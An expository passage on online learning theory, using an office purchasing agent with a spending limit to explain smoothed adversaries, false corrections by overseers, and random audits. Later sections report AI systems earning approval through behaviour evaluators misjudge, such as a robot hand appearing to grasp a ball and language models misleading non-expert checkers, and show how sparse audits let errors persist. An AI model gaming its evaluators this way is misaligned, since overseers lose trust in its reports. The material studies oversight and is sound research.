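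Smoothing may not be enough if the number of possible answers is unlimited. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2024), in *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification*, constructed a class that a learner can learn from independent random examples but not in their smoothed setting, even with σ = 1. The situations are then uniform draws, so the adversary's only advantage is in choosing the answers, which it does after seeing the whole sequence of situations. It is an open question whether the same failure can occur when the adversary must choose each answer without seeing later situations. The paper also shows that, with any fixed, finite number of possible answers, a class that is learnable from random examples remains learnable under smoothing.

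Smoothness is not always necessary either. An office that orders the same $19.99 toner every week has a very concentrated distribution of prices, but the agent can err on the toner only once. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, asked which restrictions on the adversary's distributions make learning possible, meaning that average regret per round approaches zero. Their conditions concern the regions where two candidate rules disagree. Limits of $200 and $300, for example, disagree on prices above $200 and up to $300.

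They use a variant of the mistake tree for an adversary that chooses all its distributions in advance. Each branching point is a region of disagreement to which some permitted distribution must give a probability of at least ε. If v is finite, learning is possible exactly when the depth of such trees is limited for every ε above zero. An adversary restricted to a fixed list of prices meets this condition, because the list can separate only finitely many groups of limits, but an adversary that can put any price into an ever narrower gap doesn't meet it.

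The conditions for learning are more complicated when the adversary can react to the learner, and Blanchard and Kpotufe give examples with v = 1 in which learning is possible only if it cannot. For linear rules, which include spending limits, the same restrictions are enough for learning whether or not the adversary can react. A single algorithm can learn these rules under every restriction that makes learning possible, without knowing which one applies, so an owner would not have to estimate σ before using it.

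### A sequence announced in advance

Sometimes the learner knows which situations are coming but not the right answers. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) gives the example of an airport that knows its flight schedule but must decide each day whether to assign extra passport officers. In the formal model, an adversary chooses a sequence of n situations and shows it to the learner before the first round. The answers still arrive one at a time, and the adversary can choose them as it goes, as long as some candidate fits them all.

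Hanneke and colleagues proved that the worst-case number of errors can grow with n in only three ways:

- If v is infinite, the learner can err in all n rounds.
- If v is finite but d is infinite, the number of errors grows in proportion to log n.
- If d is finite, the number of errors stays below a constant.

The logarithm comes from the halving algorithm. Once the learner knows the n situations, it can treat all rules that agree on them as a single candidate. The Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma shows that at most (en/v)<sup>v</sup> candidates remain, where e is about 2.718. Halving therefore makes at most v log<sub>2</sub>(en/v) errors. If the owner objects to everything on one side of a line in price and weight, d is infinite, but an agent with a list of its next 1,000 orders would make at most 29 errors.

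For real-valued spending limits, 1,000 different prices leave only 1,001 candidates, so the agent makes at most nine errors. The adversary can force all nine by announcing a middle price first, then the prices a quarter and three-quarters of the way along the list, then the odd eighths, and so on. In each of these groups, exactly one price falls where the agent is still uncertain, and the adversary contradicts the agent there. With a million prices, the worst case is 19 errors. For whole-dollar limits, the agent can still make ten errors even if the adversary announces all 1,023 prices in this order.

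Other classes benefit more when d is finite. In *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*, Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) proved that the worst-case number of errors is at least of order √d for every class, and exactly of that order for some. Previously, the best general lower bound was of order log d, and the largest known saving was a third of d. Knowing the situations in advance can therefore reduce a worst case of 10,000 errors to one on the order of 100, though the exact constants are not known.

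In the proof of the lower bound, the adversary can force an error whenever the remaining candidates disagree. But if only one candidate supports the answer it needs, that candidate is the only one left afterwards, and no further errors can be forced. The adversary therefore forces an error only when at least a certain share of the candidates supports each answer, and otherwise it gives the majority's answer. It starts with 2<sup>d</sup> candidates, and the sequence it has announced ensures that a single one is left at the end. Because the sequence is short enough, rounds without a forced error account for little of this reduction, so most of it must come from forced errors. With a suitable minimum share, each forced error divides the number of candidates by at most 2 raised to a constant multiple of √d, so the adversary must force at least on the order of √d errors.

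The reduction in errors depends on the learner seeing the sequence. Chase and colleagues note that an adversary that fixes the sequence in advance but keeps it secret can still force d errors on a deterministic learner.

The same three growth rates apply when there are more than two possible answers. Hanneke, Raman and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, even for an unlimited number of answers, although other dimensions then replace v and d.

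### An order chosen by the learner

An agent with a stack of pending orders could decide which to handle first. In 1994, Sally Goldman and Robert Sloan introduced self-directed learning, a model in which the learner receives a finite set of situations, picks one, acts, is told the right answer and then picks the next.

An agent needs only one error to learn a spending limit. It asks about each item in turn, starting with the most expensive. Asking is the right action while the price is above the limit. The first time the owner replies that the agent could have bought the item without asking, the agent has made an error, but it also knows that it may buy everything cheaper. This works for any number of items and for real-valued prices. The agent could also start with the cheapest item and buy until the owner objects, but its one error would then be an unauthorised purchase rather than an unnecessary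 question.

If the owner permits only items within certain ranges of price and weight, the permitted items lie in a rectangle. Goldman and Sloan showed that two errors are enough to learn such a box in any number of dimensions if the situations form a complete, evenly spaced grid. One way is for the agent to go through the grid row by row from the lowest corner, predicting that each item is forbidden. Its first error occurs at the lowest corner of the owner's box. The agent then does the same from the highest corner of the grid, and its second error occurs at the opposite corner of the box.

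A real list of orders rarely forms a complete grid, and the corners of the box may not be on the list. Devulapalli and Hanneke (2024), in *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning*, proved that with arbitrary sets of situations, the worst-case number of errors for boxes is twice the number of dimensions, or four for price and weight. The agent works inwards from the cheapest, most expensive, lightest and heaviest items, asking about each. After one error from each of the four directions, every item left on the list must lie inside the owner's box.

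Even when the learner chooses the order, the worst-case number of errors is never below v, because the learner may receive v situations for which every combination of answers is possible. Devulapalli and Hanneke show that this number equals 1 exactly when v is 1. For larger v, it can far exceed v, and an earlier construction by Shai Ben-David and colleagues gives classes with v = 3 for which it is arbitrarily large. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) shows that, with linear rules in D dimensions and n situations, a learner that chooses the order can make fewer errors than it would in a worst-case or random order, where the number is at least of order D log n.

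The guarantee covers only the items on the list. If the office agent receives a new batch of orders each month and sorts it by price, it may make one error per batch, or twelve in a year, because new prices can fall between the highest price the owner has approved and the lowest she has rejected.

### Which source fits a deployed system

For the real-valued spending limit, the number of errors ranges from one to a million, depending on the assumed source of the prices. The figures for smoothed and independent prices are upper limits on the expected number of errors. The other figures are worst cases for a deterministic agent that uses the best method for each source.

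| Who chooses the prices | Errors in 1,000 rounds | Errors in 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary with full control | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| An adversary with σ = 0.01 | below 18 | below 28 |
| An adversary that announces the list first | 9 | 19 |
| Independent draws from one distribution | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| The agent, from a given list | 1 | 1 |

A deployed AI system faces situations from several of these sources at once. Requests from ordinary users come closest to independent draws, but their mix changes over time. The argument for v/t fails when the mix changes, because the newest situation is no longer interchangeable with the earlier ones. For the cautious and bold agents, the increase in expected errors is limited, because each new distribution can at worst restart the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … If the office makes 250 purchases per quarter and its prices follow a different distribution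 each quarter, the limit on expected errors for the year rises from 7.5 to about 24.

Developers may also have a sample of the situations their system will face. Livni and Singla (2026), in *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview*, analysed a case in which an adversary fixes the whole sequence and its answers, and the learner sees a random share p of it in advance. The rest then arrives in the adversary's order. The learner's expected excess over the best rule in the class is of order

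v/p + √(vT),

and for some classes no learner can do better. With 10,000 purchases and v = 1, a preview of 1 per cent, or 100 purchases, makes both terms equal to 100. A larger preview would help little, because the second term would remain. If the learner instead trained only on the preview and ignored all later feedback, the corresponding guarantee would be of order √(vT/p), or 1,000 in this example, leaving out logarithmic factors. A representative sample is therefore much more useful to a system that keeps learning. However, Livni and Singla's algorithm is not practical for classes in general, because it has to list all the ways in which the class could label parts of the preview.

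Situations chosen by an attacker are not independent, and often they are not smoothed either. A supplier can quote an exact price, see whether the agent buys at once or asks first, and choose the next price accordingly. The agent still makes at most ten errors if the limit is in whole dollars, but if the limit can be any real number, the supplier may be able to cause an error with every quote.

A few attackers do not necessarily weaken the guarantee for everyone else. Suppose 100 of 10,000 quotes come from attackers and the other 9,900 are independent draws. The cautious agent makes at most 100 errors on the attackers' quotes and, on average, at most about 9.8 on the rest, because accurate feedback about an attacker's price can only reduce its uncertainty about other prices. All of these errors are unnecessary questions, because the agent never buys above a price the owner has approved. This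 argument relies on the simple structure of spending limits, and the one-inclusion bound for other classes does not necessarily hold when attackers choose some of the situations.

The system's actions can also affect which situations it meets next. For example, when Cursor's Composer learned to put off risky edits, it changed which edits its users saw and judged. Suppose a supplier starts at $10 and raises its price by 5 per cent after every sale, and the owner's limit is $300. The cautious agent asks 70 unnecessary questions before the price passes the limit, and the bold agent makes one error. If a supplier instead starts at $1,000 and cuts its price by 5 per cent each time the owner objects or confirms that the agent was right to ask, the bold agent makes 24 unauthorised purchases and the cautious agent asks one unnecessary question. An agent that acts on the wider part of the remaining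 range makes one error in either case. Either supplier can cause these errors without being hostile or knowing how the agent works.

Independent draws, announced lists and Livni and Singla's previews exclude this kind of feedback because they require situations that do not depend on what the learner does. The smoothed bound of Haghtalab and colleagues still holds with such feedback, provided that no reaction to the learner is too precise. But if suppliers raise their prices because the agent buys without asking, the increase does not count as regret, since the best fixed limit is judged on those same higher prices.

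## Overseers who give false corrections

The ceiling of ten errors holds whoever chooses the prices, provided the owner always answers correctly. Suppose her limit is $300, but she misreads a receipt and objects when the agent buys a $50 item. Her objection is a false correction, meaning feedback that contradicts the intended behaviour. Approving a purchase that the agent should have asked about would be another. The halving algorithm permanently removes every limit of $50 or more from its list of candidate limits, including the true one. When a $60 item comes up, the agent asks, the owner replies that it should have bought, and no candidate fits all her answers. If the agent then keeps its old list and ignores any answer that fits nothing on it, it will ask needlessly about every item from $50 to $300 for as long as it runs, so a single false correction can leave its errors with no ceiling.

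Other learners tolerate errors much better, though how well depends more on the pattern of the errors than on their number. An agent can still learn its owner's limit when she answers wrongly at random 40 per cent of the time, but it may never learn it if she is wrong 4 per cent of the time and always about the same items.

### Up to k false corrections

A crude repair is to restore the full list whenever it becomes empty. The list can become empty only if the owner has contradicted the true limit since the last restart, so k false corrections cause at most k restarts. The agent can disagree with the owner at most eleven times before each restart, because ten disagreements cut the list from 1,024 limits to one and the eleventh empties it. At most ten more disagreements can follow the last restart, so the total is at most 11k + 10, or 65 for five false corrections. This method is inefficient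 because a single false correction can make the agent relearn everything.

Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm demotes candidates instead of removing them. Every limit starts with a weight of 1. The agent adds up the weights on each side, follows the heavier side, and then halves the weight of every limit that the owner's answer contradicts. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, gives a short proof of its guarantee. When the agent disagrees with the owner, at least half the total weight was on the side it followed. The algorithm halves that weight, so the total falls to at most three-quarters of what it was. After M disagreements, at most N(3/4)<sup>M</sup> remains, where N is the number of candidates. The true limit loses half its weight at each of the k false corrections and at no other time, so it still has a weight of 2<sup>−k</sup>, which cannot exceed the total.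 Solving for M gives

M ≤ (k + log<sub>2</sub>N) / log<sub>2</sub>(4/3) ≈ 2.41(k + log<sub>2</sub>N).

For the spending limit with k = 5, this comes to 36 disagreements. Tolerating mistakes increases this number even when the owner makes none, since the same formula then gives 24, compared with ten for halving. With a larger penalty, where the agent divides weights by five instead of two, the same argument gives 29 disagreements for k = 5.

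Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1994), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, improved on this by going back to halving with a longer list. Each entry on the new list pairs a limit with a guess about which of the agent's disagreements come from false corrections. If there are q disagreements in all, each limit needs one entry for every set of at most k of them. The entry with the right limit and the right guess survives every disagreement, while each disagreement removes at least half of the list. Therefore

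2<sup>q</sup> ≤ N · Σ<sub>i≤k</sub> C(q, i),

where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of q. For 1,024 limits and k = 5, the largest q that satisfies this is 26. The agent doesn't have to store the entries one by one, because it can calculate how many of them each limit still has. But it must know k in advance, which weighted majority with a fixed penalty does not require.

The paper also uses this idea to protect learners that keep no list of candidates. Its method runs several copies of the same learner and gives them different versions of the feedback. If the owner makes few false corrections, at least one copy receives only accurate answers. This could protect a learner such as Winnow, which a single false correction can permanently mislead.

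An adversary can force at least 2k + 10 disagreements on any deterministic office agent. It first shows the agent a $512 item 2k + 1 times and contradicts it each time. The adversary gives one of the two possible answers at most k times, and it treats those answers as the false corrections. The other answer leaves 512 possible limits, enough to force nine more disagreements with accurate feedback.

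| False corrections (k) | Halving with restarts | Weighted majority | Longer list of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | An adversary can force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 21 | 26 | 13 | 12 |
| 5 | 65 | 36 | 26 | 20 |
| 20 | 230 | 72 | 65 | 50 |

For other classes, the number of candidates can again be a poor guide, so Filmus and colleagues extended the mistake tree itself. They call a sequence of answers k-realizable if some member of the class contradicts at most k of them, and they allow any tree in which every path is k-realizable. The depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind equals the smallest number of disagreements a deterministic learner can guarantee. For randomised learners, the corresponding number is half the largest expected path length. The optimal learner is a version of the Standard Optimal Algorithm that tracks how many more contradictions each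 candidate is allowed.

Expressed through the Littlestone dimension d, the two optimal numbers are

- 2k + Θ(d) + O(√(kd)) for deterministic learners, and
- k + Θ(√(kd) + d) for randomised learners.

Θ(d) means a quantity within constant factors of d, and O(√(kd)) means one that is at most a constant times √(kd). An earlier bound by Auer and Long had a leading term slightly above 2k.

The simplest class has only two candidates, "always buy" and "always ask". Here the best bound a deterministic agent can guarantee is 2k + 1 disagreements. For a randomised agent, Filmus and colleagues give the exact optimum as k + (k + ½)C(2k, k)/4<sup>k</sup>. With k = 100 false corrections, these come to 201 and about 105.7. An agent that knew the right rule from the start would still disagree with the 100 false answers, so the randomised agent has only about six more disagreements.

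The learner doesn't need to know k for this. Filmus and colleagues run the optimal learner for every possible k side by side and combine the predictions, which adds only a lower-order term. The adversary can force nearly all of the expected disagreements in a little over twice that many rounds.

### Disagreements and errors

All these figures count disagreements with the owner's answers. With two possible actions, a false answer makes a correct action look like an error and an error look correct, so k false answers can make the number of errors up to k higher or lower than the number of disagreements. For k = 5, weighted majority's 36 disagreements could mean as many as 41 errors against the owner's real limit.

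This gap makes the randomised agent's small excess less reassuring than it looks. Suppose again that the owner wants the agent either to buy everything or to ask about everything, and that over 200 purchases her answers alternate between "buy" and "ask". Whichever rule she intended, 100 of her answers are false. The agent receives the same feedback in both cases, and each action is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Its errors under the two rules therefore add up to 200, so it makes at least 100 errors under at least one rule.

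If the agent tosses a coin each time, it can expect 100 disagreements with the corrections, the same number as the rule the owner intended. Its expected regret against that rule is zero, yet half of its actions are errors. The same argument shows that whenever two candidates disagree somewhere, an adversary with k false corrections can cause any learner to make at least k errors in expectation, for every k.

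### Random faults

Alternating answers do so much damage because they cancel each other out exactly. An owner who slips at random cannot keep this up, because her true answers eventually outnumber the false ones. In 2009, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, proved an absolute bound on errors for this case. An adversary may still choose the situations. Each answer is false with probability at most η, independently of the others, and η is below one half. The actual probability can vary from round to round as long as it stays within this limit. For a class of N candidates, the expected number of errors against the intended behaviour is then at most

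ln N / (1 − 2√(η(1 − η))),

however many rounds there are.

The agent uses a randomised form of weighted majority. Its probability of buying is the share of the total weight on limits that permit the purchase. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every limit that the answer contradicts by √(η/(1 − η)). This penalty is milder when the owner may be wrong more often, and for η = 0.1 the factor is 1/3.

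To see why the bound holds, take η = 0.1 and consider a limit that prescribes the wrong action at the current price. With probability 0.9 the owner answers truthfully, and the weight of this limit falls to a third of what it was, relative to the weight of the true limit. With probability 0.1 she answers falsely, and its relative weight triples. On average, its relative weight changes by a factor of

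0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

Limits that prescribe the right action keep the same relative weight whatever she answers.

Let R be the total weight divided by the weight of the true limit. R starts at 1,024 and can never fall below 1, so its natural logarithm, ln R, starts at 6.93 and can never fall below 0. If a share s of the total weight is on the wrong side, the agent errs with probability s. In the same round, R shrinks on average to 1 − 0.4s times its previous value, so ln R falls by at least 0.4s on average. The expected total fall in ln R is therefore at least 0.4 times the expected number of errors. Because that fall cannot exceed 6.93, the expected number of errors is at most 6.93/0.4, or about 17. For other values of η, 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)) replaces 0.4. If the owner's actual rate is lower than η, the wrong limits lose weight faster.

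| Highest false-answer rate (η) | Penalty factor | Limit on expected errors, any number of rounds | Expected false answers in 10,000 rounds at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 17 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 52 | 2,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 343 | 4,000 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 1,383 | 4,500 |

An owner who makes 1,000 random slips in 10,000 purchases can thus expect at most 17 errors from her agent, so the agent can become far more reliable than the person who corrects it. An adversary who gives 1,000 false corrections could cause at least 1,000 errors. As η approaches one half, the bound for random slips grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)<sup>2</sup>, so it about quadruples each time the owner's advantage over a coin toss halves, as it does between the last two rows.

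When the owner's faults are random, each error against the owner's real limit adds at least 1 − 2η to the expected regret. An agent therefore can't have low regret and many errors, as it could when the answers alternated. At η = 0.1, the general regret bound of 186 for 10,000 purchases would allow up to 233 errors on its own. The bound of 17 is lower because it relies on the faults being independent.

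The bound is constant over time only because the number of candidates is finite. For infinite classes with finite Littlestone dimension d, Ben-David and colleagues replace ln N with d ln T, where T is the number of rounds. They simulate a set of learners, each of which runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm but reverses its action in a chosen set of at most d rounds. For any rule in the class, the algorithm would make at most d errors if that rule were correct, so the simulated learner that reverses its action in exactly those rounds reproduces the rule. At most T<sup>d</sup> simulated learners are needed, and the logarithm of this number is d ln T.

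For some classes, no learner can keep errors from growing with the number of rounds. Suppose the owner forbids one item in a catalogue of unlimited size. If one answer in ten is false, the owner also objects to about a tenth of the permitted items the first time they come up, so the first objection no longer identifies the forbidden item. The upper bound is then 23 errors in 10,000 rounds and 35 in a million. Ben-David and colleagues proved that logarithmic growth is unavoidable for this class, but left open whether the same is true of classes in general.

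### How much each answer reveals

A single false-answer rate does not describe every unreliable overseer well. Suppose the owner only skims her receipts. She lets nine out of ten forbidden purchases pass as permitted, so no η below one half covers her. But she never objects to a permitted purchase, so an agent that knows her habits can still learn from her objections, which are always justified.

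Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023), in *Robust Online Classification*, analysed feedback of this general kind. They treat the overseer's answer as a random signal whose distribution depends on the situation and on which action is right. What matters is how far apart the distributions for different right actions are, and they measure this with the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions p and q over the possible answers, it is

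H<sup>2</sup>(p, q) = Σ<sub>m</sub> (√p<sub>m</sub> − √q<sub>m</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

The Hellinger gap is the smallest Hellinger distance between a distribution the overseer might produce when one action is right and a distribution she might produce when another is right.

For random false answers at a rate of at most η, the gap is 2(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))), which is twice the denominator in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. The gap is 0.8 for η = 0.1, 0.04 for η = 0.4, and 2 − 2√0.9, or about 0.10, for the owner who skims. A learner therefore gets more information from her answers than from those of an owner who is wrong 40 per cent of the time about everything.

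The gap determines how quickly feedback can separate two candidates, such as limits of $200 and $300. A round is informative only if the candidates disagree on its price. Wu and colleagues show that a test can choose between them with an error probability of at most δ when the number of informative rounds is 2 ln(2/δ) divided by the gap. For 99 per cent confidence, that is 14 informative rounds at η = 0.1, 104 for the owner who skims, and 263 at η = 0.4.

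With many candidates, the learner runs such a test on every pair and removes any candidate that has lost too many rounds to a single rival. In each round, it follows one of the remaining candidates at random. A test between two wrong candidates can favour either one, because the feedback comes from neither. The procedure still works because, with high probability, the true candidate is never removed, and any wrong candidate that often disagrees with it eventually loses to it and is removed.

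The resulting number of errors is at most of order (log N)<sup>2</sup> divided by the gap, and for some classes no learner can do better than log N divided by the gap. The gap therefore determines the number of errors to within a factor of log N, however many kinds of answer the overseer can give. For a class with Littlestone dimension d and two possible actions, the number of errors is at most of order d<sup>2</sup>(log T)<sup>2</sup> divided by the gap.

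Neither form helps when spending limits can be any real number, because d is then infinite. But if the adversary chooses prices with limited precision, as in the smoothed setting, Wu and colleagues obtain a bound in terms of the VC dimension v. For random false answers, this bound is of order v log(T/σ)/(1 − 2η)<sup>2</sup>, apart from a term for the desired confidence.

An owner may also be reliable about most purchases but close to guessing on borderline ones, so no single η below one half covers every round. If, for every small r, the share of purchases on which her accuracy is within r of one half is at most proportional to r, then Wu and colleagues' results give an error count of order T<sup>2/3</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds even if the agent doesn't know which purchases are borderline. The total number of errors keeps growing, but they make up a shrinking share of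 the purchases.

### When the false answers fit another rule

Suppose the owner wants the agent to ask whenever the total cost, including a fixed $40 for delivery, exceeds $300. Her screen shows only the price of the item, and she forgets about delivery. The agent should therefore ask about any item priced above $260, but she always answers as if the limit were $300. The agent disagrees with her at most ten times. After that, it buys everything priced up to $300 without asking, including items from $261 to $300 that it should have asked about, and she approves every purchase.

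More feedback cannot correct this. Let h* be the intended rule and g the other member of the class that fits all the feedback. A second owner who intends g and makes no mistakes would give the same answers to the same purchases. The learner's actions depend only on the purchases and the answers, so it cannot tell the two owners apart and acts the same way for both. The feedback is accurate for the second owner, so an optimal deterministic learner departs from g at most d times. It therefore errs for the first owner in all but at most d of the rounds where g and h* differ.

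A different learning method would not avoid the problem, because any action is wrong for one of the two owners whenever g and h* differ. A learner initially biased toward h* would serve the first owner better and the second one worse.

If the agent meets 10,000 prices, with every price from $1 to $1,023 equally likely, about 391 of them fall between $261 and $300. The owner's answers are thus 96 per cent accurate, yet the agent makes at least 381 errors on average, and the number keeps growing. If only 60 per cent of an owner's answers were accurate but the false ones were random, the agent would make at most 343 errors in total on average. The theorem about random faults does not cover the forgetful owner because it requires a limit on the false-answer rate in every round, and her rate is 100 per cent for these 40 prices. Even if she remembered delivery three times in ten, the theorem would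 not cover her. Most of her answers about these items would still be false, and an agent that assumed most were true would grow increasingly confident in a limit of $300.

Cursor's Composer had an overseer with this kind of fault while its engineers were discarding every example with an invalid tool call. More users would have supplied more examples, but those with invalid tool calls would still have been missing.

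Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, makes a similar argument about models that learn mainly from human labels and preferences. Suppose that in some situations, two different truths would lead people to give feedback with the same distribution. A learner then cannot tell the two truths apart, and its error rate in those situations is at least the probability of the less likely one. Larger models and more data of the same kind do not lower this minimum.

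The paper attributes the floor to three sources: random noise in the labels, distorted preferences, and the detail lost when people put judgements into words. Noise does not always belong on this list, because the main theorem assumes that the rule that best fits the feedback differs from the one that best fits the truth. Independent false answers at a rate below one half do not create this difference, and the bound of Ben-David and colleagues shows that a learner can overcome them completely when the class is finite. The other two sources can create it, as the forgotten delivery charge does.

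Information from outside the human feedback can lower the floor or remove it. Rodriguez Dominguez's examples are running a program and retrieving documents. Judgements from another model can average out some of the noise, but in this analysis they add no fundamentally new information about the truth. For the office agent, one bank statement with delivery charges could reveal more about the fault than any number of further approvals.

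### What the overseer believes

A learner can sometimes correct for a systematic error in feedback because it has information about the error's source. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. They were right to want the ball grasped, but this mistaken belief led them to reward the wrong behaviour.

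Lang and Forré propose to credit feedback to the behaviour that the evaluator believed she saw. In their model, she rates a behaviour by adding up the values she places on the features she believes it has. Suppose she gives 5 to a video because she thinks the hand has reached the ball and grasped it, when it has only reached it. A learner that takes the rating at face value would assign 5 to reaching alone, while a learner with access to her beliefs would assign the 5 to reaching and grasping together. If she also gives 1 to a video that she correctly believes shows only reaching, the second learner can subtract to find that grasping is worth 4. It then values the behaviour in the misleading video at 1, even though she rated it 5.

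The same method would help the office agent. If it knew that the owner never thinks of delivery, it would take her approval of a $300 item as approval to spend $300 in total, and it would ask about every item priced above $260. Knowing her beliefs would let the agent tell the two owners apart, which it could not do from the same feedback alone.

With this method, the learner can work out the value of a behaviour if its real features are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator has at some point believed she saw. If every combination that can occur is such a sum, no ambiguity remains. But if she never believes that a certain feature is present, her ratings give no information about how much she would like or dislike it, and the learner needs another source of knowledge about her values.

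The exact form of the method also requires the learner to know how the evaluator forms beliefs from what she sees. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of even the features that people use, so they study looser models of belief, which only need to be flexible enough to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They make a preliminary proposal to build such models from large pretrained AI systems, but do not test it. An incorrect model of the owner's beliefs could also do harm. If she did remember delivery, an agent that assumed she forgot it would apply the $40 deduction twice and ask about items that it should buy.

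### Whether people's errors are independent

Independence is plausible for slips such as pressing the wrong button or misreading a digit, because a slip on one purchase makes a slip on the next no more likely. It is much less plausible when the evaluator lacks information or skill, because those errors cluster around output that is convincing but wrong. In the robot experiment, the false approvals came from what the video showed, so the same position of the hand could mislead another evaluator, or the same one again. Lang and Forré also describe an experiment with a simulated overseer who could not tell whether the learner had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad). The learner came to approach the ghost. In other work they cite, language models misled people who lacked the time or expertise to check answers and programs, so these people overrated the models' work.

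Training can make the clustering worse. A learner does more of whatever earns approval, including behaviour that an evaluator approves because she misunderstands it. Even if she misjudges only a small share of behaviour at first, that share can grow during training, which would make the initial false-answer rate a poor estimate of the later rate. The office agent avoids this particular problem as long as its purchases do not affect which prices it encounters.

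High agreement between evaluators is evidence that random errors are rare, but it is no evidence against shared ones. If two people judge the same cases and each errs independently on 10 per cent of them, they disagree on 18 per cent. If each errs on 25 per cent, they disagree on 37.5 per cent. But two owners who both forget the delivery charge never disagree, although both are wrong about every item from $261 to $300.

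Extra evaluators have the same limitation. If three people err independently at a rate of 25 per cent, their majority is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. For the spending limit, this lowers the bound on expected errors from 52 to 25 but takes three times the labour. But if all three forget the delivery charge, the majority is wrong as often as each of them.

To find a shared fault, someone has to check a sample of answers against the facts, such as what each order cost or where the robot's hand really was. The sample can be small if the fault is common enough. When prices are evenly spread, a random check of 100 purchases has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one item priced from $261 to $300. The checker must also know that delivery counts towards the limit, or they will repeat the owner's mistake.

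## Overseers who see only some of the errors

An owner who judges every purchase saves little time by using an agent, so in practice she will check only some of them. Suppose the office agent can no longer ask before it acts. It buys an item if it estimates that the price is within her limit, and otherwise skips it. Because it gets feedback only when she checks, it may repeat an error many times before she notices.

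### Random audits

Suppose the owner checks each decision with probability p, independently of everything else, and tells the agent the right choice only when she checks. The agent runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm on the checked decisions and ignores the rest, so she sees at most d errors. Because she sees each error with probability p, the expected number she sees is p times the expected number the agent makes. Hence

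expected errors ≤ d/p.

Christiano gives figures for an overseer who checks 1 per cent of decisions. Each error in the usual count then corresponds to an average of 100 bad decisions, the last of which is corrected. A bound of ten errors therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions on average. An adversary can reach this average by repeating the same price until the owner happens to check it. In about one run in twenty, the total would exceed 1,570.

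More checks mean fewer errors but more work. If the owner checks a fraction p of T decisions, she makes about pT checks and can expect at most d/p errors. If she considers a check as bad as an error, the total, pT + d/p, is smallest when p = √(d/T). For 10,000 decisions and d = 10, p is about 3 per cent, which gives about 316 checks and at most 316 expected errors.

The checks must also be unpredictable. If the owner looks at every hundredth decision, an adversary can put all the difficult prices between checks, and the errors never end. The errors also never end if she checks only purchases above $500 and her limit is $50.

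The argument for d/p assumes that some candidate fits every answer. Without that assumption, the agent cannot discard a limit after a single contradiction. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a bound for this case from Russo and colleagues. The learner is a version of Hedge, a randomised form of weighted majority, with N candidates. It receives feedback with probability p in each round and updates its weights only when it does. Its expected loss exceeds that of the best candidate by at most 2 ln N/p².

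| Share of decisions checked | Checks in 10,000 decisions | Limit on expected errors if some candidate fits (d/p) | Limit on excess loss in general (2 ln N/p²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 10 | 14 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 1,386 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | about 139,000 |

When 1 per cent of rounds are checked, the general bound is useless until the agent has made well over 100,000 decisions. It is weaker because rare feedback slows the learner in two ways. In a checked round, this learner sees the answer before it acts, as if it had asked, which gives it a small advantage over any fixed candidate. This advantage has to offset the noise in the weights, which limits each change to roughly a multiple of p. The changes also happen in only a share p of the rounds, and together these two effects give the bound its factor of 1/p². However, the bound holds for any losses between 0 and 1 and does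 not grow with the number of rounds.

### A false belief that most checks miss

If each check examines only a small part of a decision, the effective audit rate can be much lower than it looks. In an example from Christiano, an overseer asks an AI system whether the number of primes from 1 to 8,000 is odd or even. To judge the answer, the overseer asks the same system about the ranges 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer only if it is consistent with the other two. The overseer then picks one of the two ranges at random and judges the answer for it the same way. After about 13 steps, one number remains, and the overseer checks by hand whether it is prime.

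If the system makes no errors anywhere in this process, all its answers must be correct. It is right about each individual number, so it is right about every pair of numbers, and so on up to the full range.

Now suppose the system classifies 1 as prime and every other number correctly. There are 1,007 primes up to 8,000, but the system counts 1,008 and answers "even". It counts 551 in the lower half and 457 in the upper half, so it answers "odd" for both. Two odd numbers add up to an even one, so the answers are consistent. All the later comparisons also succeed, because the system makes the same mistake about every range that contains 1. Only the check by hand can expose the mistake, and the random path ends at 1 with probability 1/8,000.

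On average, the system therefore gives the wrong total about 8,000 times before it receives a correction, whereas a learner told about the mistake directly would make it once. The false belief has a 37 per cent chance of lasting longer than 8,000 rounds. The formula d/p gives the same average, with d = 1 and p = 1/8,000.

Christiano concludes that something must direct the learner's attention to the cases most likely to surprise it. For example, a second system that knew 1 was not prime would disagree about the total. An overseer who always followed the half on which the two systems disagreed would reach the number 1 in about 13 steps. Similarly, once the owner has approved a $300 purchase and rejected one at $340, the agent can learn only from checks on prices from $301 to $339, and would learn nothing from a check on a $20 purchase.

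### Mistakes of omission

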